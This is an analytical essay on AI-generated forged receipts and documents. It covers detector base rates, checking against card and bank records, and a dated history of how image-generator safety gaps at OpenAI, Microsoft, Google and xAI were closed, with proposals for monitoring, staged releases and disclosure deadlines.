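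There are 50 forged receipts, and the detector catches 40 of them. It also flags 20% of the 9,950 genuine ones, or 1,990. Of the 2,030 flagged receipts, only 40 are forged, which is about 2%. In general, with *f* for the share of receipts that are forged, *r* for recall and *p* for the false positive rate, the share of flagged receipts that are forged is

*f* × *r* / (*f* × *r* + (1 − *f*) × *p*).

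If an approver spends five minutes on each flagged receipt, the employer pays for 169 hours of work. At $100 each, the 40 forgeries are worth $4,000, so the checking saves about $24 an hour before the approver's wages. It also puts 1,990 honest claims under suspicion. If only 1 receipt in 2,000 were forged, about 0.2% of the flagged receipts would be forgeries.

An employer that chose a detector on accuracy alone could make this worse. The table applies Zhang and colleagues' test results to the same 10,000 receipts.

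| Detector | Accuracy in the test | Forgeries caught, out of 50 | Genuine receipts flagged | Share of flagged receipts that are forged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAPL | 79.3% | 38 | 1,741 | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.9% | 28 | 657 | 4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.3% | 25 | 119 | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.6% | 19 | 259 | 7% |

GAPL is the most accurate on a test where half the pictures are fake, but its warnings are the least reliable when forgeries are rare. Claude catches fewer forgeries but raises far fewer false alarms, so it would suit an employer with little time for reviews. Even with Claude, more than four out of five flagged receipts would be genuine. With Qwen's better results on receipts, about 90% would still be genuine. A detector that catches 80% of forgeries would need a false positive rate of about 0.4% for half of the receipts it flags to be forged.

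These calculations also assume that every forgery is AI-generated. In AppZen's latest figures, 29% of the flagged fakes were not AI-generated, and a detector trained to recognise AI images may classify those as real photographs or scans.

A detector is more useful when an employer already has reason to be suspicious. Among receipts from people who have submitted false ones before, perhaps 1 in 5 is forged. If the detector has 80% recall and a 20% false positive rate, half of the receipts it flags would be forgeries, which is enough to justify a closer look but not to discipline somebody.

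### Checking the transaction

An approver can check whether the purchase took place instead of judging the picture. PYMNTS recommends matching the receipt with the card record, including the type of merchant and the time of payment. A fake lunch receipt fails this check if the employee's card shows no payment to the restaurant, and an inflated receipt fails because the amounts differ.

AppZen found 1,471 AI-generated receipts, and Qwen recognised most of the generated receipts in its test, so PYMNTS goes too far in saying that such images offer nothing to detect and that checking card records is the only defence left. But card records have the important advantage that they don't become less reliable as text rendering improves.

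Checking a document against another record works only if the forger doesn't control that record. Journal of Accountancy's *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud* warns that a language model can invent a supplier with a long paper trail. A fake invoice will match a fake contract from the same person, so comparing the two won't expose the fraud. The approver needs a record from the bank, or a contact address found independently of the documents.

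The same principle applies to other forged documents.

| Document | Record to check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Expense receipt | The card payment | Cash purchases, and personal spending presented as business spending |
| Payment screenshot | The seller's own bank account | A payment that the buyer later reverses |
| Prescription | The prescriber, through a number from an official directory | A prescriber who is part of the fraud |
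| Photo of damaged goods | The returned item, or a live video of it | Damage that the customer caused |
| Identity document | The chip or the issuer's records | A genuine document in the wrong hands |
| Job offer or official notice | The organisation, through its public contact details | Fraud by someone inside the organisation |

Checking every transaction makes sense if it costs less than the expected loss from forgery. If 1 in 200 receipts is forged and each is for $100, the expected loss is 50 cents per receipt. Five minutes of an approver's time at $20 an hour costs $1.67, so checking every receipt by hand saves money only when receipts are above about $333. Automatic matching with card records costs much less and can cover every receipt. A seller should always check that the payment has arrived before handing over goods, because opening a banking app takes seconds and the loss could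 be the full price.

For small cash claims without a card record, an employer can check a random sample. If it verifies 10% of receipts with the merchant, it has a 99% chance of checking at least one fake from an employee who submits 45 of them. An employee who submits two has only a 19% chance of being caught, but will cost the employer much less. A provenance mark or a detector's warning can help the employer choose additional receipts to verify, but it should base any accusation on what the merchant or the bank confirms.

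## How long past gaps took to close

Employers, banks and pharmacists have to check documents themselves partly because filters lag behind what image generators can do. How long the lag lasts is hard to say, because companies announce new abilities but rarely say when somebody first misused them or when a filter began to catch the misuse.

### Four parts of the delay

The delay starts when users get the ability, and three events on the way to a tested safeguard divide it into four parts.

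| Part of the delay | Ends when | Is that date usually public? |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to first misuse | Someone uses the ability to do harm | Almost never |
| Misuse to notice | The developer learns of the misuse | Only if a complaint or news story is public |
| Notice to first fix | A safeguard is in force | Mostly when the company switches a feature off |
| First fix to tested coverage | A test shows that the safeguard catches most of the harm without blocking too much else | Rarely |

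The third part, the response lag, can be short while the fourth is very long, because developers can block a few words in an afternoon but need a test set to prove that the block works.

For fake receipts, the only certain date is the release, on 25 March 2025. Somebody presumably submitted a generated receipt to an employer between then and September, when AppZen was already flagging many of them, but the exact date is unknown. OpenAI knew about them by early April at the latest, because it was answering reporters' questions about them. The other two dates are missing, and none of the system cards OpenAI published up to September 2026 describes a safeguard specific to receipts.

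Part of a gap can also have a negative length. If red teamers find a problem before the public gets the product, they notice it before anyone misuses it, and the company may fix it before release. Outsiders and the company may also measure the gap from different dates. In 2024, OpenAI's red teamers were working with a version of GPT-4o that could produce images, months before customers had one.

### Text rendering from DALL·E 3 to Images 2.6

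OpenAI's launches give the fullest public record for text rendering. The table shows what the company published about safeguards each time.

| Date | Release | Days since the previous one | What OpenAI published about safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2023 | DALL·E 3 (date of the card) | | A red-team test of forged official documents, and new blocks on public figures |
| 25 March 2025 | GPT-4o image generation | 539 | Rendered instructions named as a risk, a safety reasoning monitor, C2PA metadata |
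| 16 December 2025 | GPT Image 1.5 | 266 | Nothing in the launch post |
| 21 April 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.0 | 126 | A biology policy for images, wider monitoring, an invisible watermark |
| 8 September 2026 | ChatGPT Images 2.5 | 140 | A joint check of uploaded pictures and requests for malicious edits, results by policy, SynthID |
| 4 November 2026 | Images 2.6 | 57 | A card covering evaluations, safeguards and provenance |

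OpenAI published less about safety for the December 2025 release than for the others. *The new ChatGPT Images is here* (2025) advertises "denser and smaller text", which is what a forger of official letters needs, but has no section on safety. Its credits list 22 people under safety, integrity and policy, so the company evidently did some safety work that it didn't describe. The system card for Images 2.0 links to a system card for the March 2025 model but only to the launch post for the December model, GPT Image 1.5, which suggests that GPT Image 1.5 never had its own card.

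OpenAI named weapons instructions as a risk of its new image generator on 25 March 2025 and published a biology policy for images 392 days later, on 21 April 2026. That interval overstates the response lag, because OpenAI's rules of March 2025 already forbade images with instructions for weapons, which partly covered the harm from the start. OpenAI also found the biological risk in Images 2.0 before launch and released the model with the new policy in force, so the public never had access to that model without the policy.

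Both figures are correct. Counting from a particular model's release favours a company that tests before launch, while counting from the first public warning measures how long outsiders waited for evidence of a safeguard designed for the most dangerous version of the problem. The second figure may be large only because the models were not yet good enough to need the safeguard, and GPT-4o's low rating in biology is some reason to think so here.

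The gap for forged documents has no end date by either measure. OpenAI first published a test of them in October 2023, and 1,071 days later its published results for Images 2.5 still had no separate row for them.

Researchers weren't much quicker. Liu and colleagues warned about fake signs in December 2022, 27 months before OpenAI's generator could produce legible text reliably, but few researchers followed up with tests. In their review of earlier work, Zhu and colleagues list three safety benchmarks from 2023 (HEIM, I2P and Unsafe Diffusion), which mainly cover unsafe content, bias and fairness. Most of the studies they cite on readable text, or on pictures that imitate the look of a credible source, appeared in 2026, after the ability had reached the public, so a developer that waited for an academic test set would have started late.

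Dedicated detectors still missed most harmful pictures in October 2026. Zhu and colleagues tested five, and the best was the only one from 2026. The other four date from 2025, and none of them caught more than about a fifth of the harmful pictures when given only the image. The newer detector's better result may be a sign of progress, but one detector is not enough to show a trend. All five are tools for outside developers, not OpenAI's own monitor.

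Shorter intervals between releases make safety gaps harder to close. A team that needed 90 days to write a policy, collect examples and test a filter could have finished with months to spare between March and December 2025, but it would have had only 57 days between Images 2.5 and 2.6. According to OpenAI, Images 2.6 also produces animated GIFs, so a check designed for a single still picture now has to handle many frames.

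### Five other cases

The text-rendering case covers one ability, mostly at one company. Other image and video tools have also had safety gaps, and several of the fixes can be dated.

Before launching DALL·E 3, OpenAI gave an early version to a small number of ChatGPT users and some trusted users on Discord. It then analysed more than 100,000 requests and found that about 3,500 images, or just under 2.6%, contained public figures. Sometimes the user hadn't asked for the person by name. The company added refusals, a longer list of blocked names and a classifier to find public figures in finished images.

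OpenAI tested the fix on two sets of 500 requests. The share of images showing a public figure fell from 2.5% to zero on artificial requests for public figures, but was still 0.7% on risky requests from the trial. This is the only one of the five cases with published data on how well the fix worked. The fix lasted until March 2025, when OpenAI deliberately stopped blocking adult public figures and let them opt out instead.

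**Sexual images from Microsoft Designer.** The block on public figures protected OpenAI's own products, but other companies also built on DALL·E 3. In January 2024, sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread across the social network X. AI Incident Database's *Microsoft Designer* dates the incident to 24 January, 113 days after the date on OpenAI's card, and reports more than 45 million views before X removed the images. They appear to have come from Designer, a Microsoft tool based partly on DALL·E 3, although nobody has established who made them.

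By 29 January Microsoft had closed the loophole, mainly by filtering the text of requests more strictly, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft and X respond to Taylor Swift AI misuse* (2024). Microsoft may have fixed it a few days sooner, because it had said the previous week that it had strengthened its safety systems. In an early sign that the fix was working, B&T's *X-Rated AI-Generated Taylor Swift Images Force Microsoft, X Into Changes* quotes a user of the tool complaining that requests for celebrities now returned "generic girls".

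Shane Jones, a Microsoft engineer, had reported a weakness in DALL·E 3 to the company on 1 December 2023, 59 days before the reported fix. GeekWire published Jones's account and the companies' replies. Jones called the Swift images an example of the abuse the report had been about. Microsoft and OpenAI both said they had investigated the technique and found that it did not get past their filters. If they are right, the 59 days don't measure how long the fix took, because Jones had reported a different problem from the one that was fixed.

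Google's chatbot Gemini gained an image generator at the start of February 2024, and users soon complained about historically inaccurate pictures, such as Asian-looking people in Nazi uniforms. Google acknowledged the problem on 21 February and announced the next day that it was pausing all pictures of people. HotHardware's *Microsoft Is Blocking Terms That Cause Its AI To Go Rogue* also describes the pause. Google began to bring the feature back at the end of August, to paying users first. The pause stopped the inaccurate pictures of people quickly and completely, but it also blocked harmless ones for about six months.

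**Real people in Sora 2.** OpenAI launched the video generator Sora 2 with an app on 30 September 2025. Living people had to consent before users could put them in a video, but historical figures were exempt from the rule. Users made disrespectful videos of Martin Luther King Jr., and on 16 October OpenAI and King's estate announced that the company had paused videos of him. Other estates could ask for the same. The missing safeguard was a policy, so OpenAI could add it without training a detector, but each family still had to find out about the problem and complain.

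**Grok's edits of photographs.** In late December 2025, X users began asking Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of women and sometimes children so that they appeared in revealing clothes. On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying users to request images from Grok on the network, which made the pictures traceable to a payment but didn't forbid them. On 14 January, it announced a technical block on such edits of real people. Journalists who tested Grok in the following weeks still obtained sexualised pictures.

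The clocks in the next table start at different events because the public dates differ, so the numbers of days are only roughly comparable.

| Case | Clock starts | Days to first fix | What the fix was | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public figures, DALL·E 3 | Early trial in 2023 | Unknown, but before launch | Refusals, blocked names, output classifier | Yes in OpenAI's tests, until it changed the rule |
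| Sexual images, Designer | Images spread, 24 January 2024 | 5 at most | Stricter prompt filter | At first, for celebrities |
| People in Gemini | Google's acknowledgement, 21 February 2024 | 1 | Feature switched off | Yes, by blocking everything |
| Historical figures in Sora 2 | Launch, 30 September 2025 | 16 | Pause for one person, opt-out for others | Only for those who asked |
| Photo edits by Grok | Trend begins, late December 2025 | About 14 | Limit to paying users, then a block | No |

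### What seems to make a fix faster

The Microsoft case allows a better comparison than the table because the same engineer, Jones, raised concerns with the company both privately and in public. Microsoft announced no change for 59 days after the private report on 1 December, but announced one within five days of the Swift images spreading. On 6 March 2024, Jones wrote to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and to Microsoft's board about harmful pictures from Copilot Designer, the image generator for Microsoft's chatbot. Two days later, The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reported that the tool was blocking some of the requests Jones had complained about.

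Microsoft faced bad press, possible legal trouble and a famous victim at nearly the same time, so this case doesn't show how much publicity, the most obvious explanation, contributed to the changes. Fortune (2024) reported that Jones had already met with Senate staff and that the FTC confirmed receiving the letter. Columbia Journalism Review noted that the White House had said it was "alarmed" by the Swift images. Microsoft may also have been working on the changes already.

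An identifiable victim also makes a gap easier to close, because the company knows whom to protect. Microsoft could block celebrities' names, and OpenAI could block King's. That approach doesn't work for false receipts, because nobody can list every employer who might receive one.

How quickly a gap closes also depends on whether the company can switch the feature off. Google could stop generating images of people and still have a chatbot and an image generator. OpenAI can't switch off legible text without giving up posters, menus, diagrams and much of what it has advertised since 2025. To block only one kind of document, it would need a filter that recognises that kind, and building the filter is the slow part.

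By these standards, the gap that allows fake receipts should take a long time to close, and so far it has. The victims are employers who lose about $100 at a time and often never find out. The pictures are dull, so they don't spread, and the ability to generate legible text is a selling point.

But OpenAI added two of the safeguards without any scandal. It found the public figures in DALL·E 3 because it was counting a trial's outputs. It added the biology policy because it tested the model before launch and had a framework that linked the result to a safeguard. A developer that wants to quickly fix harms that attract little attention can do the same by deciding in advance what action each finding will lead to.

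Fast fixes also tend to be narrow. In March 2024, Microsoft blocked several phrases in Copilot Designer, including "pro choice" and "pro life", which had produced violent pictures. The blocks also stopped people on either side of the abortion debate from using the tool to put those words on a poster. The tool still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder. Blocking the examples in the complaint was a reasonable first step, but most of the fourth part of the delay remained.

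### Why famous cases mislead

These cases are a biased sample. They are public because the harm was visible and somebody important complained. Companies seem to act fastest under those conditions, so the sample makes them look quicker than they are. It also leaves out gaps that a company closed before launch, unless the company chose to describe them, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3. That omission makes companies look slower, but I don't expect the two biases to cancel out.

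Counting only closed gaps can also make the average closing time look too short. Suppose a company has known of five gaps and closed three of them, after 5, 20 and 60 days. The other two are still open after 400 and 600 days. The average for the closed gaps is about 28 days, but the average for all five is already at least 217 days and rises each day that either gap stays open. Medical researchers have the same problem when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, so they record that those patients survived for at least as long as they were observed. A developer's log should likewise record that an open gap has lasted at least as many days as it has been open so far.

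### Finding misuse sooner

Monitoring shortens the second part of the delay, the time between misuse and the company noticing it. Even a company that can fix a problem overnight can't start until it knows about the problem.

The formula for the size of a filter test also gives the number of images to review. If a fraction *f* of all images are a certain kind of misuse, reviewing about 3/*f* randomly chosen images gives a 95% probability of seeing at least one case. The last column uses OpenAI's September 2026 figure of more than 3 billion images created a week (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, 2026).

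| Frequency of the misuse | Images to review | Cases a week at 3 billion images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 3,000 |

At the 4 billion a week that OpenAI reported in November, a one-in-a-million misuse happens 4,000 times a week.

People can review the first row's 30,000 images in 42 hours, at five seconds an image. The last row would take them about 4,200 hours, so a model has to do the first pass. Reviewing more images each day shortens the delay in proportion. A team that checks 1,000 a day needs up to 30 days to be 95% sure of seeing a one-in-10,000 misuse, and by then users will have made nearly 1.3 million such pictures. At 10,000 a day, the team needs three days, and users will have made about 129,000.

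The formula assumes that reviewers recognise misuse when they see it, which is a poor assumption for fake receipts. If only one fake in 50 looks suspicious, the number of images to check rises from 30,000 to 1.5 million. A single odd receipt also may not lead anyone to act, whereas five begin to look like a pattern. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least five cases, the team needs to check about 9.2/*f* images, or 92,000 for an easily recognised misuse that occurs in one image in 10,000.

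Reviewers need far fewer images if they choose them more carefully. If 5% of pictures are full of text and all the forged documents are among them, a reviewer who looks only at that group will find forgeries 20 times as often, and will find about as many in 1,500 images as in 30,000 chosen at random. The cheap text detector that saves money on filtering can pick out the group. Reviewers can also sample accounts instead of pictures, because 30 café receipts with different dates look much stranger together than one does alone. Both methods require staff or software to examine private pictures, most of them harmless, so a developer should remove names where it can and limit who sees the results.

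In 2023 OpenAI wrote that it had seen no evidence of large-scale use of DALL·E 2 for misinformation over the previous year. How much this shows depends on how many images reviewers examined and whether they knew what to look for. The company said it was developing ways to flag photorealistic images for review. That suits fake news photographs, but a flat scan of a certificate may not count as photorealistic, so the monitoring could miss it for the same reason the filters do. By September 2026, OpenAI said it had studied how harms occur in its live products, but it had not published what it found.

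### Reports from outside

Random sampling works badly for misuse that is rare and severe. A few dozen images among billions can humiliate one person in front of millions, and no practical sample would contain any of them. The developer will hear about such images from victims, journalists or its own staff, if it gives them a way to report them.

Jones's first report shows how this can fail. Microsoft told Jones to use its internal security system as well. According to Jones, the security team replied the same day that it handled threats to Microsoft's corporate network and accounts and that the report affected neither, so it closed the case and suggested contacting OpenAI. Jones wrote to OpenAI on 9 December, heard nothing and published an open letter five days later. Microsoft says one of its product leaders did pass the concern on and that OpenAI investigated right away.

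Whoever is right about the weakness, Microsoft's reporting channel had a coverage gap, much like a filter's. Microsoft had built the channel for reports of break-ins, so it didn't suit complaints about the images a product generates. A developer can avoid this by making one team responsible for all harmful output, including output from a partner's model, and requiring that team to send a dated acknowledgement of each report, which also makes the response lag measurable. In March 2025 OpenAI directed users to its help centre to report abuse, which serves the public but may not serve a specialist who has found a pattern.

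Public registers collect incidents across companies. *Microsoft CEO demands AI guardrails after viral Taylor Swift deepfakes* (2024), an entry in the register run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), records the affected group, the kind of harm, and why the event counts as an incident rather than a hazard, which is that harm had occurred. The AI Incident Database had gathered 31 reports of the same case. A developer about to launch a new ability can search such registers for harms that similar products caused. But the Swift entries appeared because the story was widely reported, and registers that rely on news are biased toward famous cases. They will not include small frauds such as a fake lunch receipt unless the expense-software firms and banks that see them report totals.

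### Releasing in stages

A developer can also reduce the harm during the delay by giving a new ability to a few people first. If 1% of OpenAI's users had a new model for a week at September's volume, they would make about 30 million images. A one-in-a-million misuse would occur about 30 times, instead of 3,000 if everyone had the model. The company would have to check about a tenth of those images to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one of the 30. Software could do this at that scale, but it would get harder as more people got the model.

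DALL·E 3's trial worked on this principle. Because 2.6% of images showed public figures, a random sample of about 115 would have been enough to find one. The full trial could in theory have revealed any misuse more common than about 1 in 33,000, but only if its users chose to attempt it. The trusted users made pictures of celebrities because people do that for fun, but an invited tester is unlikely to cheat an employer with a picture OpenAI is studying. To detect forgery, a trial has to include red teamers who try it on purpose, or a later, closely monitored stage open to ordinary users.

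Competition discourages companies from delaying a release. Google released Nano Banana Pro on 20 November 2025, and Fortune (2025) credits its popularity partly to how cleanly it handled text in images. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then declared a "code red" to improve ChatGPT over the following eight weeks. On 16 December, 26 days after Google's release, OpenAI began rolling out its own new image model to all ChatGPT and API users. No published evidence shows that the hurry affected OpenAI's safety work, but a month-long staged release would have been hard to defend inside the company.

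Developers can release a single feature in stages instead of a whole model. OpenAI could let everyone make posters and infographics on the first day and hold back realistic prescriptions until the monitor has a tested rule for them. OpenAI would need a working definition of a prescription, which it will have to write anyway. It should also check that older models get the same rule. When GPT Image 1.5 came out, OpenAI kept the previous version available, and a fix that covers only the newest model leaves the gap open for anyone who selects the old one.

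### Deadlines borrowed from software security

Software had a similar problem, with researchers reporting flaws and then waiting months for companies to fix them. It became customary for researchers to report a flaw privately and publish it after a fixed time, whether or not the company had acted. The deadline puts some of the pressure on a company that publicity would, even when few people know about the flaw. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in widely used software, made 90 days a common standard and allowed only seven when attackers were already using the flaw.

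The same two deadlines could apply to image filters. When misuse is already happening, the developer would have seven days to put a temporary measure in place, such as blocking a phrase or limiting how many documents one account can make. Tested coverage would be due within 90 days. Microsoft would have met the first deadline in January 2024, and X would have missed it with Grok. OpenAI's 392 days would have missed the second by ten months, if the clock starts at its own warning and only an image-specific policy counts.

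The analogy with software flaws is weaker here because an engineer can usually show that a flaw is gone, whereas a better filter only catches a larger share of the harm. The deadline therefore needs a target agreed in advance, for example that the filter catches at least 80% of 300 new forged prescriptions and flags no more than 1% of harmless control images. Without a target, a company can block only the reported example and declare the problem fixed.

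Publishing what a filter misses is also riskier than publishing a security flaw. A security flaw stops being useful to attackers once customers install the update, but a description of the filter's gaps may stay useful for years if nobody finds a good remedy. A researcher can leave out the requests and publish the kind of harm, the share missed and the date of the private report, which is enough for customers and regulators to see that a deadline has passed.

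The company should decide beforehand what it will do if it can't meet the deadline. It could refuse all unmarked copies of prescriptions until the filter works, with little inconvenience to most users. Receipts have too many honest uses for that, so a daily limit per account is probably the most it could impose.
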